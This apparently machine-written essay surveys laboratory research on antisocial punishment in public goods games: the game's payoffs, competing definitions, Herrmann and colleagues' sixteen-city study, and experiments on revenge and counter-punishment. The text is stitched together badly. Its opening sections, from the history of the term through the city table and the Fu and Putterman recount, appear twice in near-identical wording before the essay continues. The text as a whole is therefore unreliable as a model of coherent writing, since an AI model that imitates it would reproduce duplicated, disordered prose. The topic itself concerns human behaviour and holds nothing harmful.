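# Why cooperators get punished: revenge, pre-emptive retaliation, spite and do-gooder derogation

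## The game in which cooperators are punished, and how often it happens

In laboratory games about cooperation, members of a group can put money into a common project and then pay to fine one another. Most people who pay for a fine use it against free riders, who put in little but still share in the proceeds. Some fine members who put in as much as they did or more, which is called antisocial punishment. This seems odd because the punisher is spending money to fine someone whose contributions have made the punisher richer.

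According to *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013), the earliest record of cooperators being punished comes from an experiment that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published in 1992. Participants shared a resource that anyone could overuse, as fishers share a fishery. According to *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), participants mostly fined over-users, but they also fined some people who had held back.

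The behaviour then went by several names. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman called it "perverse" punishment in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (2004). Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher called it "spiteful" in 2005. The name that stuck, "antisocial", came in 2008. It is also the safest of the three because it only describes who is fined, while "spiteful" assumes a motive and "perverse" assumes a bad effect on contributions.

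### One round, worked through

Nearly all the evidence comes from the public goods game with punishment. The version to know is the one that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran around the world. Four people each receive 20 tokens, worth real money. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whoever put it there. A member's earnings are therefore

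earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so each player earns more by keeping everything, whatever the others do. Yet all four earn 32 tokens each if everyone contributes everything, compared with 20 if everyone keeps everything.

In the punishment stage that follows, members see what each of the others contributed, and each may assign zero to ten deduction points to every other member. A point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target, an impact ratio of 3. Sylwester and colleagues remark that researchers settled on this ratio by convention, for no particular reason. Everyone decides at the same time, and nobody learns who fined them. The same four people play ten rounds together.

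Suppose the members contribute 20, 16, 10 and 2. The project holds 48 tokens and pays 19.2 to each member.

| Member | Contributes | Keeps | Receives from the project | Earns before fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| D | 2 | 18 | 19.2 | 37.2 |

In every round, the members who contribute more earn less than the others. The project pays everyone the same amount, so the difference in earnings between two members equals the difference in their contributions. The most generous member is therefore the poorest before any fines. A even ended up with slightly less than the 20 tokens she would have had if no one had contributed.

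Now suppose B spends four points on fining D, and D spends three on fining A. B drops to 19.2 tokens. D loses 12 tokens to B's fine and pays 3 for his own, which leaves him with 22.2. A falls to 10.2. Together, the two fines destroy 28 of the group's 108.8 tokens. D cannot be retaliating for B's fine, because they act at the same time; he would have to wait for the next round to do that. A knows only that she has lost 9 tokens. As far as she can tell, B or C may have fined her for making them look stingy.

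### Who counts as a cooperator

D's fine on A is antisocial punishment by any definition. Whether other cases count depends on the definition used, so published figures on how much antisocial punishment occurs are hard to compare.

Herrmann and colleagues call a fine antisocial if the target contributed as much as the punisher or more. Four members can fine each other in twelve ways, and in the round above six of those would count: B fining A, C fining A or B, and D fining anyone. Other researchers compare the target with the group average, here 12 tokens, which also gives six fines. D fining C no longer counts, because C gave less than the average. A fining B now counts, although A gave more than B and may think that 16 is not enough. In practice, Cinyabuguma and colleagues count only fines on a group's top contributor, which leaves three of the twelve. Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014),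 in *Justine Effect*, likewise define antisocial punishment as punishment of the members who contribute most, in groups of twelve.

When the target is compared with the punisher, a fine counts as antisocial even if both contributed the same amount. So if all four members contribute nothing and one fines another, the fine counts as antisocial, even though nobody has done anything prosocial. In some of their analyses, Cinyabuguma and colleagues classed the members of a tied group as top contributors if everyone had given nine or ten units out of ten, and as bottom contributors otherwise.

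Even by the strict standard, which counts only fines on a top contributor, there are many cases. Cinyabuguma and colleagues re-examined five earlier treatments, two run at Brown and three by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, whose 2000 paper had shown that fines can keep contributions from collapsing. In the three treatments where groups stayed the same, fines on a top contributor made up 25%, 28% and 35% of all punishment events. In the two where the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, the shares were 8% and 14%. Ertan and colleagues, who reviewed their own and others' experiments using the group average as the standard, put the share at about 20% or more.

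These fines do harm beyond the money they destroy. In the two Brown treatments, each experimental dollar taken from a top contributor was associated with a drop of about 0.54 dollars in that person's next contribution, while a dollar taken from a bottom contributor was associated with a rise of 0.54 to 0.64. Ertan and colleagues report that the result holds after controlling separately for rank, which they did because top contributors might drift down and bottom contributors might drift up even without fines.

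Punishing cooperators costs enough to affect whether punishment is worth allowing. In Brown's ten-round treatment, the option to fine raised average contributions from 4.75 to 6.93 out of 10, but average earnings were slightly lower than without it (12.52 against 12.85, a difference that is not statistically significant). Cinyabuguma and colleagues calculate that the same contributions with 20% less punishment would have closed the gap. Of the money spent on punishment, 18% went on punishing top contributors.

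Few people vote to allow the punishment of cooperators. Ertan and colleagues let groups decide by majority vote whom their members could fine, and in 160 votes no group ever allowed fines on above-average contributors, though low contributors were more likely than others to vote for them. So it seems that individuals engage in antisocial punishment when nothing stops them, but groups forbid it once they can make rules.

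### Sixteen cities

In 2008, Herrmann and colleagues showed that the punishment of cooperators could not be dismissed as noise by running the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Until then, it had looked like a minority habit in a few American and European student samples. They chose students of similar age and middle-class or upper-middle-class background, most of whom did not know each other, so that differences between cities would not simply reflect differences in who took part. The students played ten rounds without the punishment stage and ten with it.

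People in every city fined free riders, and the cities differed only weakly in how harshly they did it. In Boston, participants spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing a member who had given 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 punishing one who had given 11 to 20 less. The cities differed much more in how harshly people punished members who had given the same or more. Boston had the least of this antisocial punishment and Muscat the most. In some cities, participants punished equal and higher contributors as harshly as free riders.

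The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment, with the mean contributions (out of 20) that Herrmann and colleagues report.

| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
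| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Without fines, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. When fines were allowed, Boston's average nearly doubled, while Muscat's did not change. With fines available, mean contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston, and cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). The option to punish led to an at least weakly significant increase in contributions in 11 cities. It made no significant difference in the other five, which nobody had seen before in comparable experiments in the United States and Western Europe.

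The ranking of cities appears to depend little on which contribution the target's is compared with. In *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, Fu and Putterman recounted the data using the group average instead of the punisher's own contribution. Across the 16 cities, the share of punishment that is antisocial and the share that hits average-or-better contributors have a rank correlation of 0.93. The average-based count fits targets' reactions slightly better, probably because targets can see the group average but not who fined them.

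A more basic check is to drop the relative measures and test whether people who contribute more tokens receive more punishment. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, estimated this relation city by city and found no city where it was positive. Each extra token contributed was generally associated with 0.05 to 0.10 tokens less punishment, and only Riyadh and Muscat showed no significant relation. Members who contributed nothing sometimes fined full contributors, but they fined other zero contributors more often. I take this as an important limit on the punishment of cooperators.

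## The game in which cooperators are punished, and how often it happens

Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who contributed at least as much to the group as the punisher did. Researchers observe it in laboratory cooperation games, where group members can put money into a common project and then pay to take money away from one another. Most people who pay to do this target free riders, who put in little but still share in the proceeds. Antisocial punishment seems odd because it costs the punisher money and its target has been making the punisher richer.

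Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, trace the earliest record of cooperators being punished to an experiment that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published in 1992. Participants shared a resource that anyone could overuse, as fishers share a fishery, and they could fine one another. According to the summary in *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), most of the fines went to over-users, but some went to people who had held back.

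The behaviour at first went by several names. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman called it "perverse" punishment in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (2004), and Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher called it "spiteful" in 2005. "Antisocial" came in 2008 and became the usual name. It is also the safest, because it describes only who is punished, whereas "spiteful" assumes a motive and "perverse" assumes a bad effect on contributions.

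### One round, worked through

Nearly all the evidence comes from the public goods game with punishment. The version to know is the one that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran around the world. Four people each receive 20 tokens, worth real money. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whoever put it there. A member's earnings are therefore

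earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so each person earns more by keeping everything, whatever the others do. Yet all four earn 32 tokens each if everyone contributes everything, compared with 20 each if everyone keeps everything.

In the punishment stage that follows, members see what each of the others contributed, and each may assign zero to ten deduction points to every other member. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target, an impact ratio of 3. Sylwester and colleagues remark that researchers settled on this ratio by convention, for no particular reason. Everyone decides simultaneously, and nobody learns who fined them. The same four people play ten rounds together.

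Suppose the members contribute 20, 16, 10 and 2. The project holds 48 tokens and pays 19.2 to each member.

| Member | Contributes | Keeps | Receives from the project | Earns before fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 19.2 | 29.2 |
| D | 2 | 18 | 19.2 | 37.2 |

Before anyone is fined, members who contribute more earn less than those who contribute less. This holds in every round because the project pays everyone the same amount, so the gap in earnings between two members always equals the gap in their contributions. A has ended up with slightly less than the 20 tokens she would have had if the whole group had kept its money.

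Suppose B now spends four points on D, and D spends three points on A. B drops to 19.2 tokens. D loses 12 tokens to B's fine and pays 3 for his own, which leaves him with 22.2. A falls to 10.2. The two fines destroy 28 of the group's 108.8 tokens. D's fine cannot be a response to B's, because both happen at once and any response has to wait for the next round. A knows only that she has lost 9 tokens, and cannot tell whether B, C or D fined her.

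### Who counts as a cooperator

D's fine on A is antisocial punishment under every definition. Other cases count under some definitions but not others, so published figures on the amount of antisocial punishment are hard to compare.

Herrmann and colleagues call a fine antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Four members can fine each other in twelve ways, and in the round above six of those would count: B fining A, C fining A or B, and D fining anyone. Other researchers compare the target's contribution with the group average, here 12 tokens. Six fines still count, but D fining C is no longer one of them, because C gave less than the average. A fining B now counts, although A gave more than B and may think that 16 is not enough. Cinyabuguma and colleagues count only fines on a group's top contributor, which leaves three of the twelve. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna,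 Houdek and colleagues, 2014), which uses groups of twelve, likewise defines antisocial punishment as punishment of the members who contribute most.

Comparing the target's contribution with the punisher's also classes fines between equal contributors as antisocial. If all four members contribute nothing and one fines another, the fine counts as antisocial, even though nobody has done anything prosocial. Cinyabuguma and colleagues avoided this in one of their analyses. When all members of a group had given the same amount, they treated everyone as a top contributor if that amount was nine or ten units out of ten, and as a bottom contributor if it was zero.

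There are many cases even under the strict measure, which counts only fines on a top contributor. Cinyabuguma and colleagues reexamined five earlier treatments, two from the Brown group and three by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, whose 2000 paper had shown that fines can keep contributions from collapsing. Such fines made up 25%, 28% and 35% of all punishment events in treatments where groups stayed the same throughout, and 8% and 14% where the experimenters reshuffled groups every round. Ertan and colleagues reviewed their own and others' experiments, counting fines on above-average contributors, and put the share at about 20% or more.

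These fines destroy money and also reduce later contributions. In the two Brown treatments, each experimental dollar taken from a top contributor was associated with a drop of about 0.54 dollars in that person's next contribution, while each dollar taken from a bottom contributor was associated with a rise of 0.54 to 0.64 dollars. Ertan and colleagues report that the result holds after controlling separately for rank, which matters because top contributors might give less over time, and bottom contributors more, even without fines.

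Whether punishment is worth having depends partly on its cost. In Brown's ten-round treatment, contributions averaged 6.93 out of 10 with fines and 4.75 without, but average earnings were slightly lower with fines (12.52 against 12.85, a difference that is not statistically significant). Top contributors received 18% of the punishment, and Cinyabuguma and colleagues calculate that 20% less punishment would have closed the earnings gap if contributions had stayed the same.

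Ertan and colleagues let groups decide by majority vote whom their members could fine. In 160 votes, no group ever allowed fines on above-average contributors, though low contributors were more likely than others to vote for allowing them. Antisocial punishment therefore looks like something that individuals do when nothing stops them but that groups forbid once they can make rules.

### Sixteen cities

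In 2008, Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Their study made it harder to dismiss the punishment of cooperators as noise, since it had previously been seen only as a minority habit in a few student samples. They chose students of similar age and comfortable background who mostly did not know each other, so that differences between cities would not simply reflect who took part. The students played ten rounds without the punishment stage and ten with it.

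Participants in every city fined free riders, and how harshly they did so varied only weakly between cities. In Boston, for instance, they spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing a member who had given 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 punishing one who had given 11 to 20 less. Punishment of members who had given the same or more varied much more. Boston had the least of this antisocial punishment and Muscat the most. In some cities participants punished equal and higher contributors as harshly as free riders.

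The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment, with the mean contributions (out of 20) that Herrmann and colleagues report.

| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
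| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Without fines, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. When fines were available, Boston's average nearly doubled and Muscat's stayed the same. Mean contributions in the game with fines ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston, and cities with more antisocial punishment tended to contribute less (rank correlation −0.90). The option to fine raised contributions in 11 cities, with at least weak statistical significance. It made no significant difference in the other five, although it had always raised contributions in comparable earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe.

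Boston's place at the low end seems inconsistent with the Brown figures, where a quarter or more of punishment events hit a top contributor. The difference is probably due to how the figures are calculated. Herrmann and colleagues average the spending over every occasion on which someone could have fined an equal or higher contributor, including the many on which nobody did. The Brown figures are shares of the fines people actually imposed. Where most members contribute nearly everything, there are few free riders to fine, so a handful of antisocial fines can be a large share of a small total.

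The ranking of cities, at least, hardly changes when targets' contributions are compared with the group average instead of the punisher's own contribution. Fu and Putterman reclassified the data this way in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*. Across the 16 cities, the share of punishment that is antisocial and the share that hits average-or-better contributors have a rank correlation of 0.93. The average-based count fits targets' reactions slightly better, perhaps because targets can work out the group average but cannot see who fined them.

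A more basic check, without the relative yardsticks, is whether people who contribute more tokens receive more punishment. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, tested this in each city and found none where they did. Each extra token contributed generally went with 0.05 to 0.10 tokens less punishment, and Riyadh and Muscat were the only cities with no significant relation. Members who contributed nothing sometimes punished cooperators, but they punished other zero contributors more often. Antisocial punishment therefore occurs alongside the ordinary punishment of free riders and almost nowhere outweighs it.

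Some of the evidence supports reading the −0.90 correlation as fines driving cooperators to give up. Groups with more antisocial punishment contributed less in rounds 2 to 10, even after Herrmann and colleagues controlled for each group's first-round contributions and its city. Fu and Putterman find that in the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, each point assigned to an average-or-better contributor went with a fall of about 0.24 tokens in that person's next contribution. They find no clear fall in the other eight cities. Free riders also responded less to fines where antisocial punishment was common. A point from a higher contributor went with a rise of about 1.6 tokens in the free rider's contribution in Boston, but under 0.4 in Muscat. One possible reason is that raising your contribution makes little sense if people will fine you for that too.

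But the cities that later spent most on antisocial punishment had also contributed least in the first round of the game with fines, before anyone had been fined (rank correlation −0.78), so part of the difference was there from the start. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, which used two-person prisoner's dilemmas, found that antisocial punishment went up when the experimenters raised the level of cooperation, the reverse of the city pattern. Antisocial fines probably do hold contributions down, but the −0.90 does not measure the size of that effect.

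The harm also depends on the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found the same harm in Southern Europe with the standard payoffs. When they changed one rule so that the smallest contribution determined the whole group's outcome, punishment raised contributions substantially and left people better off.

To explain why cities differ, Herrmann and colleagues looked at norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law in the surrounding society. They measured civic norms by how unjustifiable people in a country consider tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging in the World Values Survey, and the rule of law by an index of confidence in the country's courts, police and contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either was weak. Punishment of free riders was harsher where civic norms were strong, but it did not vary significantly with the rule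 of law.

These links are less certain than the differences between the cities themselves. The regressions use nearly 20,000 individual decisions, but the 16 cities are in only 15 countries, so each national score can take at most 15 values. Many other national traits follow the same pattern. Sylwester and colleagues list income per head, democracy, individualism and the acceptance of unequal power, among others, and concede that the relative importance of so many interrelated predictors is hard to determine. They favour competition for status as the explanation.

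### The candidate motives

Herrmann and colleagues called revenge a likely explanation in most cities, because people who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They also suggested that some participants might enjoy dominance or want to earn more than others, and that low contributors might resent do-gooders for making them look bad. People might distrust anyone who seems too generous, punish any departure from what the group normally does, or treat strangers as outsiders. Some punishment might even be well meant, intended to get someone who gave 14 to give 20.

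Four motives involve some hostility or defensiveness towards the target, and most of the later experiments bear on one or another of them:

- Revenge is punishing because one was punished before.
- Pre-emptive retaliation is punishing someone because one expects to be punished by them. (Herrmann and colleagues do not list it.)
- Spite is a willingness to pay in order to lower another person's payoff, either to come out ahead or for the sake of the harm.
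- Do-gooder derogation is disparaging or punishing people whose good conduct makes one's own look worse.

The 16-city design cannot separate these four motives, because all of them can lead to the same fine on the same person. Suppose the group in the worked example has reached round five and D, still contributing 2 tokens, fines A, still contributing 20. D has probably taken several fines by now, so he has something to avenge. He can expect more of them, and A is a likely source. Each point he assigns costs him 1 token and A 3, which puts him 2 tokens further ahead of her. Her 20 also makes his 2 look bad.

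The design doesn't separate these motives either. The groups stay together for ten rounds, so from the second round on D could nearly always be avenging something done earlier, and until the last round he could also be acting out of fear of what comes next. The impact ratio never changes, so we can't tell whether D would still pay to fine A if the fine cost him as much as it cost her. Contributions and deduction points don't show what he expected A to do. Anonymity makes the motives even harder to distinguish, because a D who wants revenge has to guess who fined him. The sensible guess is a high contributor, who is also the person he would pick if he merely resented her generosity.

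## Revenge for earlier punishment

In the worked example, D lost 12 tokens to a fine from B, but he doesn't know who fined him. If he wants revenge in round two, he can only guess from the other members' contributions of 20, 16 and 10. People who fine free riders mostly contribute a lot themselves, so A and B look like better guesses than C. If he picks A, he fines someone who never fined him, and his fine is antisocial punishment.

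This is blind revenge, and Herrmann and colleagues suggested it in the opening paragraphs of their 16-city study.

The guess about who does the punishing has to be right, and there is evidence that it usually is. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, ran the game online with 320 people from 41 countries. The more a player contributed, the more they punished members who had given less, and the less they punished members who had given more. D also has to find the same person again. When experimenters reshuffle the players' labels every round, as some do, he can only look for someone who contributes as his punisher probably did.

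The same reasoning leads A to suspect a low contributor instead, because she contributed the most and anyone who fined her gave less than she did. If she takes revenge on D, her fine looks exactly like ordinary punishment of a free rider. Revenge therefore produces antisocial punishment mainly when the avenger is a low contributor, and some of the punishment that researchers count as prosocial may also be revenge.

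People who suspect a cooperator of fining them may not want revenge. Sylwester and colleagues point out that they may conclude they deserved the fine, and use this to explain why, in 12 of the 16 cities, people who received antisocial punishment did not go on to contribute less. So for D to take revenge, D has to resent the fine as well as guess who imposed it.

### The test in the 16 cities

If revenge matters, people who receive more punishment in one round should do more antisocial punishing in the next. The simplest measure of this is the correlation between the two, the retaliation correlation, which researchers have also applied to language models. It can mislead, because low contributors both attract more fines and impose more antisocial ones, so the two would go together even if nobody took revenge. Herrmann and colleagues therefore used a regression that holds contributions fixed.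 For D and A in round two, it has roughly this form:

points D assigns to A = constant + b × (points D received in round one) + c × (D's contribution) + d × (A's contribution)

A positive b means that people who had just received heavier fines imposed heavier fines themselves, holding constant their own contributions and those of their targets.

Across all the cities, Herrmann and colleagues found that having been punished earlier had a positive and highly significant effect on antisocial punishment. In individual cities, the effect was highly significant in seven, weakly significant in two, positive but insignificant in six, and negative but insignificant in one. The insignificant results are weak evidence that revenge was absent in those cities, since each city had only about 70 participants on average, or 17 to 18 groups. The direction of the effect is more informative, because if there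 were no effect anywhere and each city's sign were a coin toss, 15 or more of the 16 signs would be positive only about once in 4,000 tries.

The pattern is therefore probably real, but it need not be revenge. It could also arise in two groups of four in which everyone contributes 10 tokens every round. In one group, each member habitually assigns one point to each of the others every round, while in the other nobody assigns any. Nobody in either group reacts to anything, yet the people who received three points last round are the ones who assign points this round. The regression would give a clearly positive b, and holding contributions fixed would not change that, because everyone contributes the same.

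Other explanations would produce the same result:

- Losing 12 tokens may put D in a bad mood, so that he fines people without caring whether they fined him.
- D may be someone who picks fights. He fines A every round, A hits back, and the punishment he receives is a result of his own habit.
- A fine in round one may lead D to expect another in round two, in which case he is acting on what he fears and not on what has already happened.

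The online experiment by Salahshour and colleagues shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. Punishment received in the previous round predicted antisocial and prosocial punishment about equally well (coefficients of 0.032 and 0.033). If blind revenge by low contributors were the only cause, the effect should appear mainly in punishment of high contributors. A bad mood would produce nearly equal coefficients, but so would revenge if low contributors blame high contributors and high contributors blame low ones, as D and A do above.

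### When people know who fined them

Better evidence comes from experiments on counter-punishment, in which people can see who fined them and then fine again. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, ran five versions of the game with 120 students in Rennes. Groups of four stayed together for 20 periods, with six groups in each version. Each punishment point took away 10% of what the target had earned before fines, and points became more expensive the more a player assigned to the same person. The versions differed in what players learned before they could fine again.

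| Version | What players learn before fining again | Mean contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No second chance to fine | 15.49 |
| No Revenge | Who fined the other members, but not who fined them | 16.17 |
| Full Information | Who fined whom, including who fined them | 10.59 |
| Revenge Only | Who fined them, but not who fined the others | 7.21 |
| Six-stage | Who fined whom, with five chances to fine | 9.93 |

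The most useful comparison is between No Revenge and Full Information. In both, players could fine twice and saw how the other members had treated one another. The only difference was that players in Full Information also learned who had fined them, and their contributions were more than a third lower (significant at the 1% level). Bad moods and hostile groups do not easily explain this drop, since players could be just as angry in either version. But in Full Information they could direct their anger at the person who had fined them, and free riders could use that to make punishing them costly.

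Denant-Boemont and colleagues also tested for revenge directly, by checking whether players gave more points in the second fining stage to the members who had given them more in the first. They did in all three versions with two fining stages. The coefficient was largest in Revenge Only, at 1.15, and it was about as large in the very first period (1.24), when no feud or group habit had had time to form. (These come from a type of regression for data with many zeros, so they overstate the number of extra points that players actually assigned.)

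However, the coefficient was also positive in No Revenge (0.66), and slightly larger than in Full Information (0.52), although players in No Revenge could not see who had fined them. Denant-Boemont and colleagues suggest that this was blind vengeance, with players assuming that whoever fined others heavily had probably fined them too. Their own estimates fit this poorly, because members in No Revenge who had fined others more than average received fewer points in the second stage, other things equal. If players had made that assumption, those members should have received more. A simpler possibility is that players who had lost a lot fined more people, and so were more likely to fine their actual punisher. If so, part of the coefficient in the other versions may have the same cause. The difference in contributions is therefore stronger evidence for targeted revenge than these coefficients.

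In one group in the six-stage version, revenge went back and forth. A member who had contributed 12 tokens assigned five punishment points to a member who had contributed nothing. The free rider answered with one point, the contributor with three, the free rider with two, and the contributor with two more. Both of the free rider's replies were antisocial punishment. Under the experiment's payoff rules, and leaving out any punishment involving the other two members, the free rider lost everything he had earned in that period (32.8 tokens) and still had to pay for the points he had assigned. The contributor went from 20.8 tokens to slightly below zero.

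In a group that stays together, retaliation may also raise a free rider's future earnings. In Revenge Only, above-average punishers who received retaliation fined less in the next period, by about half a point for each point they received. A free rider who expects this could retaliate purely to protect those earnings.

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, removed most of that incentive. One version of his experiment reshuffled the groups and changed players' identifying numbers every round. After the fines, there was one last stage in which players could fine only those who had fined them. Nobody could respond to a counter-fine or build a reputation for hitting back. Players still answered a quarter of the 136 fines. In 55% of those replies they returned exactly as many points as they had received, and in 13% they returned more. These players paid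 to hurt someone with almost no prospect of gaining from it. The published version, Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, concludes that cooperators become less willing to punish free riders who can hit back, and that cooperation then breaks down.

In Kamei and Tabero's (2025) *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, revenge did not clearly depend on whether the first fine was fair. Students at the University of York played either as individuals or in teams of three that made each decision together. The impact ratio was the usual 3, and, as before, players could hit back only at their own punishers. Among individuals, those who had fined a below-average contributor lost an average of 1.9 points to counter-punishment, and those who had fined anyone else lost 2.9, but the difference was not statistically significant.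 Teams also hit back at both kinds of punisher with similar force.

This suggests that people take revenge on whoever fined them, whether or not they deserved the fine. The targets are mostly people who punish free riders, because they impose most of the fines. In the first fining stage, losses from fines on below-average contributors were about five times as large as losses from other fines. People seeking revenge can therefore end up fining cooperators without having anything against cooperation.

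The teams discussed each decision beforehand by online chat, which gave Kamei and Tabero a record of the teams' reasons. Two coders classified the messages, and only the code for suggesting hitting back for an emotional reason reliably predicted counter-punishment. Kamei and Tabero conclude that emotion alone drives counter-punishment. That is probably too strong, because the code includes the proposal to hit back, and teams that propose hitting back are likely to do it. Still, no code for a more calculating motive predicted counter-punishment.

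### Why people avenge fines they earned

It is easier to see why A would resent a fine than why D would, since D contributed 2 tokens while living off everyone else's contributions. In *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2023) propose that even guilty people hit back if they think the punisher acted out of personal revenge and not to uphold a rule.

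They tested this by changing who did the punishing. Two people each received 30 units of experimental money, and the first could take 0, 5 or 10 units from the second. In one condition, the victim could then pay a flat 5 units to cut the taker's earnings by anything from 10% to 100%. In the other, only an uninvolved third person could do so. In both conditions, the taker could then pay 5 units to cut the punisher's earnings in the same way. Takers chose a response to every possible level of punishment before learning which one they had received, so the responses to victims and third parties can be compared at the same severity.

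Takers were 66.3% more likely to counter-punish when the victim punished them than when a third party did, and victims lost 64.6% more to counter-punishment than third parties. According to the supplement by Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis, 60% of takers who faced a third party would not have hit back at any level of punishment, compared with 25% of those who faced their victim. The gap was widest for punishments that took more than half of the taker's earnings. A general bad mood cannot easily explain the difference, because the taker loses the same amount in both cases. If the result carries over to the public goods game, revenge should be common there, because everyone who can punish a free rider has also lost money to the free riding.

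The evidence that beliefs about motives cause the difference is thinner. It comes from surveys in which people imagined taking $10 from someone and then losing $20 as punishment, which would have left the two equal. They considered punishment by the victim more biased than the same punishment by a third person. But these people had not been through the experiment, and the survey put the two cases side by side and asked which was more biased, which may have encouraged them to find a difference. There is also another possible reason why takers hit victims harder: someone who has just taken money from a person may already care less about that person's earnings. And takers who had taken nothing also hit back somewhat more at the second player than at a third party, although there was no offence for that player to avenge. (That difference was not significant.)

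Twardawski, Mischkowski and Hechler (2026), in *Severity over source*, asked people who had been punished why they thought the punisher had done it. Participants could steal up to 15 points from someone else, and either the victim or an observer could then spend points to fine them, with each point spent taking three from the thief. The 174 thieves who were fined then rated possible motives, such as making them feel bad, boosting the punisher's self-worth or promoting harmony. The researchers preregistered their predictions, including that thieves would attribute more hostility to victims than to observers.

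Thieves thought the punisher was about equally hostile whether the victim or an observer imposed the fine (a standardised coefficient of −0.01). Thieves who received harsher fines were much more convinced that the punisher wanted to hurt them (0.64), and those who believed this were less willing to reconcile. Thieves also thought observers cared more about their own reputation than victims did, which was the only predicted difference between the two that appeared.

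These results do not contradict the finding that people retaliate more against victims, since thieves in the 2026 experiment had no chance to retaliate. But they make it less likely that people do so because they believe victims have worse motives, since the punished thieves did not believe this. Each thief saw only one kind of punisher, whereas the survey respondents compared two. In an exploratory analysis, Twardawski and colleagues found that thieves punished by an observer felt worse and were less generous to a stranger afterwards than those punished by their victim.

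The results of the two experiments are more consistent on severity. Takers in the 2023 experiment planned heavier counter-punishment when they were punished more heavily, especially by the victim, and thieves in the 2026 experiment read more hostility into heavier fines. It is still unclear whether this perceived hostility leads to revenge. The 2026 study measured beliefs about motives without manipulating them, and the punishers chose how severe to be, so people who feel worse after a fine may be quicker to assume bad intentions.

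Another, simpler reason why people avenge fines they earned may be that many do not think they earned them. When Twardawski and colleagues asked the thieves whether their own behaviour had been wrong, they tended to disagree, with an average answer of 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 6. They had taken an average of 11 of the 15 points available. A free rider who has only kept his own tokens, as the rules allow, could find it even easier to see a fine as an unprovoked attack.

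### Fines with nothing to avenge

Revenge requires an earlier punishment, so it cannot explain antisocial punishment that comes first, such as D's first-round fine on A. It also cannot explain a small amount of punishment in the experiment by Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis, where some people paid to cut the earnings of a partner who had taken nothing from them, before anyone had punished anyone. The average cut was about 10% of the endowment.

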